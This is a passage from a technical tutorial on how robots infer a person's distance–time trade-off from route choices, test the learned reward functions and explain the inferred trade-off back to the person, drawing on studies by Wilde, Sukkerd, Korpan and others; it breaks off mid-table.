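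The routes in the last question also tie at λ = 2, but the differences between them are five times as large. Someone with λ = 3 would give the answer that fits their λ 99 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for E or F. So the robot can make a question easier to answer by increasing all the differences between the routes in proportion, which keeps the tie at the same λ. This works as long as a minute counts as much on a long drive as on a short one.

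### Learning about weights or about paths

An earlier rule chose the question expected to rule out the most candidate weights, which halves the range if the answers are perfect. When answers are imperfect, the robot multiplies its belief in each weight λ by the probability of the answer given λ, then counts how much total belief disappears. This can badly overrate a question. If the two routes are identical, each answer has a probability of one half for every λ, so either answer removes half the total belief even though it provides no information about λ.

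Information gain avoids this mistake, but it still measures progress by how much it narrows the weights. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith object that many different weights lead to the same path. Their rule selects two paths, each the best under some plausible weights, for which choosing the wrong one would be worst for the person.

Suppose the robot must choose among three roads for a trip: a short one (10 km, 20 minutes), a slight variant of it (10.2 km, 19.5 minutes) and a fast one (14 km, 12 minutes). Its estimated range for λ is still 1 to 4.

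| Question | Ranges the answer could leave | Largest difference in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short road or variant | 2.5 to 4, or 1 to 2.5 | 0.3 min |
| Short road or fast road | 2 to 4, or 1 to 2 | 8 min |

The first question halves the range but only settles a choice worth at most 18 seconds. The second splits the range less evenly but could prevent a much larger loss.

The rule that Wilde and colleagues propose scores each pair of paths P and Q by

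cost of P under Q's weights / cost of Q under Q's weights + cost of Q under P's weights / cost of P under P's weights

and multiplies this by the robot's belief in both sets of weights. Before that multiplication, the short and fast roads score up to 2.29, and the short road and its variant score about 2.01.

Information gain would also reject the question comparing the short road with its variant, because it is so hard to answer. But information gain can keep the robot asking questions when the answer wouldn't affect which route it chooses. If the person only ever makes the trip with routes A, B and C, the robot would choose B for every λ from 1 to 4, so it doesn't need to ask about E and F.

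The researchers compared their regret rule with information gain in three simulated tasks, with ten questions per trial. In the simplest, a car drove on a three-lane road, and four features, such as speed and distance from another vehicle, described its driving. Both rules led to equally good paths overall, although information gain estimated the weights more accurately. When they added more features, the regret rule brought the typical path close to the best one by the eighth question. With information gain, the median path was still about 5 per cent worse after ten questions.

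The third task involved a mobile robot with 19 unknown weights. The regret rule found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions. Information gain needed eight questions to reach a median error of zero, and its average error was still about 15 per cent. The regret rule's questions were also easier in the simplest task, where the simulated person answered 94 per cent of them correctly, compared with 84 per cent for information gain. In the 19-weight task, both figures were 99 per cent.

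These are good reasons to prefer the regret rule when the robot only needs to plan well, although the answers came from the usual logit model, not from real people. To state the person's exchange rate, the robot may also need to ask about weights that don't affect today's route.

### Putting a price on a rule

People often express preferences as rules, such as "don't drive through the loading area", without knowing what a rule makes them give up. In *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning through Interaction* (2018), Wilde, Kulić and Smith give each rule a time penalty, equal to the smallest time saving for which the user would let the robot break it. They score a path by adding its travel time to the penalties for the rules it breaks.

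The system starts with a path that breaks no rules, then offers alternatives. In one example, the first path took 62 seconds, and another took 46 seconds but crossed an area that the user had asked the robot to avoid. If the user accepts the faster path, avoiding the area is worth at most 16 seconds to them, and if they reject it, avoiding the area is worth at least 16 seconds.

The robot can often settle the path without learning each price. In a smaller example, the paths are:

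| Path | Time | Areas crossed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | none |
| Second | 4 | both |
| Third | 6 | only the first area |

Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights on the two areas. If the user prefers the second path to the first, then w₁ + w₂ ≤ 4. If they then prefer the third to the second, w₂ ≥ 2. w₁ could still be anything from 0 to 2, and w₂ anything from 2 to 4, but the third path is best for every remaining combination.

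Wilde, Kulić and Smith tested this on the layouts of real industrial facilities, with simulated users who had set between 4 and 20 rules. The system settled on a path after five to eight rounds. In a second experiment, with random penalties for breaking rules, 57.4 per cent of trials produced a better path than the one that obeyed every rule. The simulated users never contradicted themselves, so the tests are weak evidence of how many questions a real user would need to answer. The method is also unsuitable for safety rules that the robot must never break, because it assumes that a large enough time saving could justify breaking any rule.

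### Corrections and counter-proposals

A person can also volunteer evidence by correcting the robot's path. Suppose the robot proposes A and the person redraws it as B. This shows that the person prefers B to A, so λ is below 4. It doesn't show that λ is at least 1, as a free choice of B would, because the person may have improved the proposal without looking for the best route. If the robot had proposed C instead, redrawing it as B would have shown that λ is above 1 but set no upper limit.

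In *Learning User Preferences from Corrections on State Lattices*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith use one inequality of this kind for each correction. Their map of a university campus has 2,752 cells, each with its own unknown weight, so a single correction leaves very many possible sets of weights. The program chooses weights that satisfy the inequalities, change little from cell to cell and stay close to a neutral value. This lets the robot learn to avoid a whole area after the person redraws one path through it.

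In simulations with 20 rounds of corrections, the robot's median error on new trips was 2 per cent when the simulated person always drew the best path and 3 per cent when they drew a random improvement. That difference may be noise, because an earlier experiment with perfect corrections and apparently the same settings gave an error of 7 per cent. Still, corrections evidently don't have to be perfect to be useful.

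Wilde and colleagues also assume that a person who makes no correction has seen the best possible path. But a person may think the path is good enough, or be too busy to redraw it, so the robot should treat the lack of a correction as much weaker evidence than a correction.

A question such as "Why not take the main road?" can also contain a counter-proposal. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *RADAR-X*, describe a planning assistant that treats the alternative in such a question as a sign of hidden preferences. In their example, a fire chief wants a plan that includes small engines, big engines, a social media post and an address to the press. The planner's rules allow only one kind of engine and only one way to inform the press, so the assistant can respond in three ways:

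- It can produce a workable plan that keeps as many of the requested actions as possible.
- It can show the chief each pair of conflicting actions and ask which to keep.
- It can list the largest combinations that would work and ask the chief to choose one.

The closest plan requires no further answers, but it may drop the actions the chief cares about most. Asking about the conflicts reveals more about the chief's preferences, but the search for conflicts grows quickly with the number of actions. For these four actions, finding the conflicts or the workable combinations took about 30 seconds.

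Valmeekam and colleagues tested the assistant's explanations on 35 students but did not test whether it inferred preferences correctly. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 12 asked why the assistant had not suggested the plan they had chosen, and 20 asked why it had suggested its own. A person may also propose an alternative because of a false belief, like the chief's belief that both kinds of engine could go out together, so the assistant should correct the facts first and then see whether the person still wants the alternative.

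### Reasons in words

If the person says "I took B because I hate motorways", the robot learns about an objective it had left out. It can then drop the lower limit of 1 for λ, which came from the motorway, and is less likely to mistake a dislike of motorways for a wish to save distance.

A person who says "I'd like something faster" narrows the range without naming a rate. If the robot had proposed A, the person must prefer B or C to it, so λ is at most 4. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, use remarks like this to teach a robot arm. They point out that a choice between two paths gives at most one bit of information, while a remark also shows what the person wants to change.

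Their program learns to represent paths and remarks as lists of numbers, so that adding the numbers for "move farther from the stove" to those for a path gives the numbers for a path farther from the stove. It then infers from the remark that the person prefers the changed path to the original, and probably also to the paths that other remarks would have produced, since the person chose to mention the stove.

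Ten people tried this with a real robot that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 remarks and, separately, made 20 choices between pairs of paths. Remarks took 11.3 per cent less time per question, including typing, and scored 23.9 per cent higher on average in the participants' ratings. Nine people found remarks time-efficient and one said the same of choices, but eight found choices convenient, compared with six for remarks. The program could process remarks only about objects it had seen in training. It also picked the paths to show at random, so better-chosen questions might have changed the comparison.

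### Naming the uncertain objective

Two studies from 2026 tested whether a robot gets better answers when it first says what it is unsure about. Suppose a person demonstrates several drives with almost the same travel time but very different numbers of traffic lights. They may not mind lights, or they may have been too focused on time to think about them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this kind of variation to find objectives a person may have neglected while showing a robot arm what to do.

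The program compares the variation in each objective with the variation expected from people who do and don't control that objective. In simulations with irrelevant objects on the table, a language model first removed objectives that a typical person would ignore. The robot then says, for example, that it is unsure how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (2025), which Merker and colleagues cite, also tries to supplement demonstrations with language, using instructions from the person.

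Twelve people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. They knew to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and the laptop. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after hearing which objective the robot was unsure about. A score from 0 to 1 measured how good the robot's chosen paths were by the intended weights.

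| Before the new demonstrations | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its current attempt | −0.016 |
| Robot names the objective | +0.021 |

The improvement after naming the objective was small but statistically significant. It came largely from how the program used the demonstrations. Because the robot had directed the person's attention to one objective, the program relied on the new demonstrations mainly for that objective and on the old ones for the rest. Without this adjustment, the change was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

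Naming the objective did change people's behaviour, though. They reported concentrating on that objective, whereas those who watched the robot's attempt often misidentified the problem. Naming the objective didn't significantly reduce workload or the time per demonstration. Five people preferred having the objective named, five preferred watching the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance.

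In the second study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two simulated paths. The program keeps what it has learned about well-demonstrated objectives, discards its estimates for neglected ones, and assumes irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks questions by information gain, so it asks mostly about the neglected objectives.

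Another twelve people answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions, with and without the corrected starting beliefs, and with and without an explanation naming the neglected objective. Both changes significantly improved the robot's score, and each helped more when combined with the other. The explanation also made the questions easier to understand and answer, and reduced workload. It didn't significantly improve people's sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four conditions didn't differ significantly.

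The choices were far less physically demanding than the demonstrations in the first study (3.8 against 31.7). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but not significantly.

In both studies, the researchers told participants what the robot should take into account and made sure the robot always named the right objective. The results therefore show that naming an objective can help when the diagnosis is correct. They don't show how well the robot would diagnose real people's demonstrations or handle preferences the researchers hadn't chosen.

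Directing a person's attention to only one objective can also prevent the robot from learning about the trade-off. If the robot says "please focus on travel time" before offering E or F, a person who follows the instruction will choose F whatever their λ. Merker and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations with one neglected objective. With an explanation, the robot's score peaked after a few questions and then fell, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that objective against the others. One participant was unsure "how much to prioritize" the named feature. To learn an exchange rate, the robot should mention both objectives, for example by asking whether saving two kilometres is worth four extra minutes.

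### When to stop asking

The robot can stop asking questions when every remaining λ leads to the same route. With only distance and time, it only has to check the two ends of the range, because a route that is best at both ends is also best everywhere in between. In their 2018 paper on pricing rules, Wilde, Kulić and Smith prove the equivalent for several weights, where the robot has to check every corner of the remaining region. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of answers, so their program checks only some of them.

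This standard is often too strict, since the remaining routes may differ very little. In the earlier choice between a 10 km road that takes 25 minutes and a 14 km road that takes 15, either road could be 6 minutes worse, so it makes sense to ask about E and F. If the person chooses F, the longer road is best for every remaining λ, and the robot can stop. If they choose E, the shorter road can be at most 2 minutes worse, and the robot has to decide whether avoiding that loss is worth another interruption.

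A robot that has to report the person's exchange rate to them may need more answers than one that only has to plan this trip. But repeating questions with the same difference in route length eventually stops helping. If the range is 1.9 to 2.1 minutes per kilometer, and a question divides that range using routes that differ by 2 km, the better route will be worth less than half a minute more to the person, whichever it is. The robot can ask about routes that differ more, but if the map has none that the person would realistically face, it should report the range it has.

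## Testing the inferred trade-off

Before relying on an estimate of λ, a careful builder would test it, starting with the test that needs no real people:

1. Simulate people with known weights and see whether the robot recovers them.
2. Hold back some of a real person's journeys and see whether the robot predicts them.
3. Plan trips on a new map and measure the regret, which is how much worse the robot's routes are than the best ones by the person's true cost.
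4. Let people judge the result.

### Simulated people with known weights

The first test uses a simulated person. The builder picks a value of λ such as 3, generates journeys from it, runs the inference and compares the estimate with 3. If the estimate still differs from 3 after thousands of journeys, either the program has an error or the map can't separate the weights.

A correct answer proves little if the simulated people choose by the same rule the robot assumes. For example, a test that used only logit drivers would never reveal that drivers who haven't heard of the motorway can double the estimate of λ. The builder should also simulate people who overlook routes, misjudge travel times or follow a different rule.

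Wilde and colleagues partly did this when they tested their regret rule for choosing questions. Their robot's model had people answering 15 per cent of questions wrongly, however hard the question, while the simulated people made more mistakes when two paths were similar. But the model still included exactly the features those people cared about. The researchers also drew the weights at random, so some simulated people may have wanted the car not to follow the road.

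*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) used both simulated and real choices to compare two assumptions about how people choose between short pieces of behaviour. The first is that people prefer the piece with the higher total reward, and the second is that they prefer the piece that departs less from the best possible behaviour. Some of the simulations paired simulated people who followed one assumption with a robot that relied on the other. Because simulations alone couldn't show which assumption describes people better, the paper also tested both on real people's choices, where the second led to significantly better results in four of the five ways of dividing the data.

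### Why closeness of weights is a poor score

Suppose the true λ is 3 and the robot's estimate is 1.5. The robot would pick B from the original three routes with either value, so the error does no harm there. But between E (5 km, 15 minutes) and F (7 km, 11 minutes), the robot picks F, which is worse for the person by the equivalent of 2 minutes. An estimate of 4.5 is just as far from the truth, but with it the robot would correctly pick E.

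| Estimated λ | Choice from A, B and C | Loss | Choice from E and F | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | B | 0 min | F | 2 min |
| 4.5 | A | 2 min | E | 0 min |

Many robotics papers measure closeness by alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true lists of weights:

alignment = (w′ · w) / (length of w′ × length of w)

Alignment equals 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. It also depends on the units. In kilometres and minutes, the estimates of 1.5 and 4.5 have alignments of 0.965 and 0.995, so 4.5 looks better. In metres and seconds, both have an alignment of 0.996.

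*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives an example of a robot that trades path length against jerky movement. The true weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both have an alignment of 0.98 with the true weights. For one destination, the first estimate has a regret of 0.08 and the second 0.52. For another, the first has a regret of 0.17 and the second has none.

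They also prove that no alignment below 1, however high, limits the regret. For example, a robot that estimates λ as 2.9 instead of 3 would choose the wrong route if the faster of two routes was 40 km longer and saved 118 minutes. The person would lose the equivalent of 2 minutes, and making both differences ten times as large would raise the loss to 20 minutes. But with only distance and time, the loss can't exceed the error in λ multiplied by the difference in length between the chosen route and the best one. In a town where these lengths differ by at most 10 km, an error of 0.1 would mean a loss of at most one minute per trip.

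To find out how often alignment misleads in less extreme cases, Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew 100 random sets of weights for each of three tasks and treated every set as an estimate of every other. The tasks were moving a robot near people, driving a car and serving drinks with a robot arm. The average correlation between alignment and the reward the robot collected was only 0.41 to 0.45, and for individual users it ranged from −0.39 to 0.96.

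### Predicting journeys held back

Researchers can score predictions of a real person's choices without knowing the true weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) gives this as the main advantage of the log-likelihood, which is based on the logarithm of the probability that the robot gave to each choice the person made. Averages closer to zero are better. If a person has λ = 3 and β = 0.5, and the robot knows β, the expected scores are:

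| Held-back trips | Score | With λ = 3 | With λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | Routes predicted correctly | 72% | 72% |
| A, B or C | Average log-likelihood | −0.64 | −1.05 |
| E or F | Routes predicted correctly | 73% | 27% |
| E or F | Average log-likelihood | −0.58 | −0.84 |

On the first map, counting correct predictions doesn't reveal the error because B is the most likely route under both values of λ. The log-likelihood does reveal it, because the robot with λ = 1.5 assigns far too much probability to C and too little to A. On the choice between E and F, that robot scores worse than a coin toss, which would score −0.69.

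The result depends on which journeys the builder holds back. In the earlier traffic-light example, trips between the same two places couldn't reveal the missing objective, so holding back every trip to certain destinations is a better test. Tien et al. (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that learned rewards could have very low test error and still fail in situations unlike the training data.

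Scoring each road separately can also be misleading. Suppose a person can take ten streets that each take 1 minute, or a single road that takes 10.5. If the robot estimates 1.1 for each street and 10.5 for the road, its estimates correlate perfectly with the true times, yet it chooses the slower single road because its small errors on the streets add up to a minute. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from simulated teachers with several objectives, therefore recommends checking both the individual steps and the ranking of whole behaviours.

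### Regret on a new map

Closing one road can create a new map for testing the inferred trade-off. With λ = 3, the person ranks the three routes B, A, C, with scores of 40, 42 and 48 minutes. With λ = 1.5, the robot ranks them B, C, A. Both choose B, but if B closes, the robot takes C, which is 6 minutes worse for the person than A. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) use a similar example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* to show that good behaviour on one map can hide a wrong reward function.

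The learned reward can also be right while the planner fails to find the best path. The builder can check for this by scoring the planner's route and the person's route with the learned weights. If the person's route scores better, the error is in the planner. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports that a learned reward can also fail when a program uses it to learn new behaviour from scratch, and recommends testing this directly.

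Good results on one map predict good results on another only in some tasks. Wilde and Alonso-Mora found average correlations between training and test rewards of 0.44 for moving near people, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. For driving, the rank correlation was 0.76, so training results predicted the order of the estimates in testing better than the size of their losses.

Wilde and colleagues' earlier study is more encouraging. Its driving test changed only the starting position of the other car. Path error in training had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the new situations, compared with 0.28 for weight error. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. But for a mobile robot with a separate weight for each area of a building, neither error predicted path error in new situations, since a trip gives little information about areas it doesn't pass through.

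Testing on a single new map is therefore not enough. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest choosing test cases that are likely to expose errors. If one drive along B shows only that λ is between 1 and 4, the builder should include several pairs of routes, each tying at a different value in that range.

Outside simulations, the true λ is unknown, so nobody can calculate the exact regret. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a reward function from a very large set of human data and treating that function as the truth when testing methods that use less data. Any bias in the large data set will also affect the test.

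### Measuring the distance between cost functions

Planning takes a lot of computation for some robots, so researchers have looked for ways to compare two reward functions without it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares how the two functions rank a large and varied set of paths. Other methods measure the difference between the functions themselves.

Such a number must ignore differences that don't affect behaviour, including the potential shaping described earlier. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, does this in two steps. It first uses averages over places and actions to remove any potential from both functions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between what remains and converts it to a distance:

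EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

This distance is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret of the best behaviour, provided that the moves sampled for the comparison cover those in that behaviour. A large distance doesn't imply large regret.

EPIC's averages include moves between every pair of places, even impossible ones, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward is unreliable for such moves because the training data contain nothing like them. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of where each action leads to keep the comparison close to possible moves.

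Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that also depend on where actions lead. One version replaces the cost of each road with

cost of the road + expected cost from its end − expected cost from its start

where the expected costs are those of a driver who turns at random. On the earlier map with a start S, a junction M and a goal G, the original and shaped costs become identical:

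| Road | Original cost | Adjusted | Shaped cost | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to M | 6 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| M to G | 10 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| S to G | 20 | 2 | 22 | 2 |

STARC then divides each list by its overall size, so that units don't matter, and measures the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when both functions rank all possible behaviour in the same order. This is a stricter condition than having the same best behaviour, a distinction that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also draws. Setting λ to 3 or 1.5 gives the same best route among A, B and C but a different order for the other two.

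Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance sets an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst behaviour. These limits apply to one environment and don't cover changes to it, such as a new road.

An experiment compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random problems. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above. Changing how EPIC measures size and distance reduced its correlation to 0.052. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between two equivalent functions was about 0.90 instead of 0, though the distances to functions that really differed were larger. These estimates are therefore better for ranking candidates than for deciding whether a candidate is good enough.

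For a robot with a short list of objectives and a fast planner, calculating the regret on many trips is simpler and more informative. All three distances also need a true reward function, or a stand-in for one.

### Checking simulated trade-offs against people

In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested their simulated travellers against human judgement. They studied programs that revise a travel request to allow trade-offs the traveller would accept. For example, someone who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 might accept 3.3 if meals average under $30. Each simulated traveller has a hidden formula that determines which plans are acceptable.

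Twenty students each judged six scenarios, choosing between a plan that met the original request and one that didn't. In half the scenarios, the second plan offered a trade-off that was acceptable under the formula. In the other half, it was a decoy that involved the same sacrifice in return for something the traveller didn't care about.

| Kind of trade-off | Chose the plan outside the request | Chose the decoy |
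|---|---|---|
| Pay more for something better | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Accept something worse to pay less | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Give up one feature for another | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Total | 42 of 60 | 11 of 60 |

The difference is large and statistically significant, and the researchers chose the analysis in advance. But the results for individual scenarios are uncertain because only ten people saw each version. Two of the real trade-offs won by just six votes to four, and half of the participants chose one of the decoys.

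The students also judged on behalf of a traveller described in a short profile, not for themselves. The profile listed what the traveller cared about and marked the decoy's benefit as unimportant, and the researchers had picked scenarios where the trade-off was easy to infer from the profile. The study is good evidence that people apply a written set of priorities much as the formula does. It can't show that they would accept these trade-offs on their own trips, or that a robot could infer their priorities from their choices.

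Participants' individual choices matched the simulated traveller's 76 per cent of the time. No fixed set of answers could have matched more of their choices, because the participants disagreed with one another. A builder who tests a robot only on simulated travellers with perfectly consistent judgements will therefore probably overestimate how quickly it learns from people.

To test a person's own trade-off, the builder could offer them the robot's route and an ordinary planner's route for a trip they have to make, without saying which is which. This would take many trips, since people sometimes choose the worse route by mistake.

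### Signs of each kind of failure

- **Faulty program or uninformative map:** the robot can't recover the weights of simulated people who follow its own choice model.
- **Wrong choice model:** the robot recovers those weights, but fails when simulated people overlook routes or misjudge times.
- **Missing objective:** the robot predicts new trips between familiar places well and trips elsewhere badly.
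- **Too little evidence:** several values of λ predict the held-back journeys about equally well but choose different routes on a new map.
- **Faulty planner:** the person's route has a lower cost than the planner's under the learned weights.
- **Habit or constraint mistaken for preference:** the robot predicts the person's usual journeys, but the person prefers other routes when free to choose among them.

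## Telling the person what trade-off they seem to have made

After one drive along B, the robot can conclude that λ is between 1 and 4 minutes per kilometre, provided its assumptions about the person are right. It still has to express this in words that the person can understand and correct. Korpan and Epstein built programs that describe a robot's own choices in sentences, and parts of their method can be used here.

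### How Why-Plan makes a sentence

Why-Plan answers the question "Why does your plan go this way?" It assumes that the person wants to minimise one objective, such as length, while the robot minimises another, such as crowding. The program then works in four steps:

1. Run A* once for each objective. This gives the robot's plan and a guess at the plan the person had in mind.
2. Score both plans on the person's objective. The robot's score minus the person's is D_H, which can't be negative because the person's plan is the best one on that objective.
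3. Score both plans on the robot's objective. The robot's score minus the person's is D_R, which can't be positive.
4. Turn each difference into a phrase and put the phrases into a template.

The designer chooses the ranges that correspond to each phrase:

| Phrase | Difference in length (D_H) | Difference in crowding (D_R) |
|---|---|---|
| a bit | up to 1 | above −500 |
| somewhat | more than 1, up to 10 | −500 to just above −1,500 |
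| a lot | more than 10 | −1,500 or below |

In Korpan and Epstein's example, the difference in length (D_H) is 9.6 and the difference in crowding (D_R) is −6,729, so the robot says there may be "a somewhat shorter way" but that its own is "a lot less crowded". If D_H is zero, the robot mentions only the crowding. If both differences are zero, it says its plan is just as short and equally crowded.

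Korpan and Epstein tested the program on a robot travelling to 40 destinations in a simulated office of 60 by 90 metres. The program produced 3,327 explanations in an average of 4.9 milliseconds each, fast enough to prepare one at every step and give it only when somebody asks. Korpan and Epstein judged the sentences intelligible themselves and left tests with other people for later. In a later system (Korpan and Epstein, 2021), the robot makes several plans, each with its own measure of quality, and chooses among them. It can contrast its choice with the other plans and describe how confident it is.

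### Describing the person's choice instead

With suitable ranges for driving, the same template could produce this sentence for the person who took B: "Although there is a somewhat shorter way, yours is a lot faster." This is true, but it compares B only with A, so it fits any λ up to 4. It also leaves out how many minutes the driver saved for each extra kilometre.

Why-Plan is given both objectives in advance and compares only two plans. To describe a person's choice, the robot first has to infer the weights by comparing the person's plan with several others.

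The signs of the differences are no longer certain either. If the person takes G, which is longer and slower than B, none of Why-Plan's templates fits. The robot should then ask about the choice instead of describing a trade-off.

### Choosing what to mention

A good explanation leaves out whatever made no difference to the choice. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier program that does this for a robot's individual movements. The robot uses "Advisors", simple rules such as getting close to the target or keeping away from obstacles. Each Advisor scores every possible movement from 0 to 10, and the robot makes the movement with the highest total.

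To decide which Advisors to mention, WHY calculates

(score for the chosen movement − the Advisor's average score) / standard deviation of the Advisor's scores

and leaves out any Advisor whose result is close to zero. In one example, two Advisors both give the chosen movement 10. The first gives the alternatives 0, 1 and 1, so its result is 1.49 and the robot mentions it. The second gives them 0, 8 and 9, so its result is only 0.71 and the robot doesn't. In the same way, a robot describing someone's drive has no reason to mention traffic lights if every route has the same number of them.

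The robot must also choose which rejected routes to mention. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, gives a method for choosing them when a robot explains its own plan. For each objective, the program looks for another Pareto-optimal plan that improves that objective by a set amount. It reruns the planner with the improvement as a requirement and very little weight on that objective, so the planner mainly minimizes the other objectives.

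The robot then fills in a template. For example, it says that another route would get it there 5 minutes sooner but add 0.4 expected collisions, and that the time saved is not worth the extra collisions. If no other plan could do better on an objective, the robot says that its plan is already the best on that objective.

Starting from B, a search for a shorter route finds A, and a search for a faster one finds C. These two routes limit λ. Suppose the map also has D, the ring road, which is 11 km and takes 14 minutes. If the faster route must save at least one minute, the search finds D instead of C, because D is shorter. The person's choice of B over D shows only that λ is at least 2/3, which is a weaker limit than the 1 that comes from C. If the faster route must save at least four minutes, the search finds C.

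Sukkerd and colleagues recommend a fairly large improvement for a different reason: a contrast between nearly identical plans may not help the user much. They treat the size of the improvement as a target that a plan can miss at a penalty, so the robot still has an alternative when the target is demanding. A robot describing a person's trade-off can instead mention the routes that set the two ends of the range, which it already found while inferring λ.

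Their program also handles objectives that have no standard unit. The robot in their example tries not to intrude on people in private areas, and the planner gives each area penalty points. The point total would mean nothing to a user, so the robot reports how many places on the route are "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive". A robot could describe crowding the same way, by saying that the person walked an extra 50 metres to avoid two packed corridors.

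### A sentence for the driver who took B

The robot can now describe the choice as follows:

> You drove 2 km further than the route through town and saved 8 minutes. You didn't drive another 4 km on the motorway to save 4 more minutes. If you were considering only distance and time, saving a kilometre seems to be worth between one and four minutes to you.

The first two sentences describe the routes, and they stay true even if the robot has misunderstood the person. Only the last sentence is an inference, and it includes the condition it depends on. "Distance is twice as important as travel time" is an inference without its evidence. Whether it is true also depends on the robot's units, and even with those fixed, one drive along B isn't enough to show that it is.

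The longer version is also easier to understand, because the person can picture driving two more minutes to avoid a kilometre, whereas "twice as important" leaves them guessing what the robot is comparing.

The largest advantage is that the person can see where the robot went wrong. A driver who has never heard of the motorway will notice the mistake in the second sentence. If the robot gave only the ratio, the same driver might reply that time matters more to them than that, and the robot would adjust the weights without learning that the driver didn't know about the motorway.

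The longer version takes more time to say, so a robot that speaks aloud could start with the last sentence and give the rest if the person asks why.

### Wording the uncertainty

WHY also answers the question "How sure are you that this is the right decision?" It first measures agreement among the Advisors:

G = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the average score for the chosen movement divided by 10. It then calculates T, the number of standard deviations by which the movement's total score exceeds the average total. The robot's confidence is

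L = (0.5 − G) × T

and the robot says that it is "not" sure if L is at most 0.0375, "only somewhat" sure if L is at most 0.375, and "really" sure above that. In the example with the two Advisors, there are four in all and the chosen movement has an average score of 5.5. This gives a G of about 0.50, a T of 0.66 and an L close to zero, so the robot is not sure.

In simulated journeys to 230 destinations, the robot made 84,920 decisions by adding up scores. Its confidence was high for about 2 per cent of them, moderate for 43 per cent and low for 55 per cent. Korpan and colleagues chose the cut-offs after inspecting thousands of decisions, but they call them ad hoc and planned to adjust them after tests with people. WHY took less than 3 milliseconds on average to produce an explanation, and its sentences scored at about an American sixth-grade level (age 11 or 12) on a standard readability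 formula.

The formula can also give the wrong reason for doubt. If all four Advisors score a movement 5, then G is 0.5 and the robot says "My reasons conflict", although the Advisors agree exactly. More importantly, L measures how strongly the robot's rules favour a movement, not how likely the movement is to be right.

After one drive along B, a robot that has inferred λ with Bayes' rule could add "I'm 87 per cent sure" to the range of 1 to 4, but this figure depends on the assumed prior and β, which the person knows nothing about. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several kinds of explanation in experiments where people worked with software agents, and reported shortcomings in confidence scores and benefits from counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have happened under different conditions. A counterfactual for the person who took B would be "If saving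 a kilometre were worth less than a minute to you, I would have expected you to take the motorway."

The range itself is a clearer way to express most of the doubt, and its form should depend on the evidence.

| What the person did | What the robot could say |
|---|---|
| Took B once | "Saving a kilometre is probably worth between one and four minutes to you." |
| Took A once | "Saving a kilometre is probably worth at least four minutes to you. I can't tell how much more." |
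| Took A twice, B 16 times and C twice | "Saving a kilometre seems to be worth about two minutes to you, give or take half a minute." |
| Took D once | "You drove 3 km further than the main road to save 2 minutes, but you didn't drive 1 km more to save another 2. I can't find one rate that fits both." |
| Took G once | "The main road is shorter and faster. Did you have another reason for going this way?" |

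If the 20 trips seem to have been mostly habit, the robot should describe what the person usually does and leave out any estimate of what a kilometre is worth to them.

The robot can't list every assumption, so it should mention the ones that would change the answer. "This assumes you knew about the motorway" is a useful warning because the lower limit depends on that assumption and the person can easily confirm or deny it. "My information may be incomplete" is also true, but it gives the person nothing to check.

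### Evidence that naming the alternatives helps

Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations online with 106 people, seven of whom they excluded for invalid answers. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, and had to treat them as their own priorities. They then saw three plans for a robot delivering a package and judged whether each was the best available plan at those prices. The robot had planned with the same priorities in half of the scenarios and with different ones in the rest.

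All 99 participants saw the robot's plan on a map, along with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. A group of 50 also saw explanations that contrasted the plan with one to three alternatives.

The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with explanations as without (95 per cent interval 2.03 to 7.12). The paper later describes these people as "3.8 times more likely to be correct", but odds are not probabilities, and the difference is large here. For a typical participant and question, the fitted model implies these chances of a correct judgement:

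| | Without explanations | With explanations |
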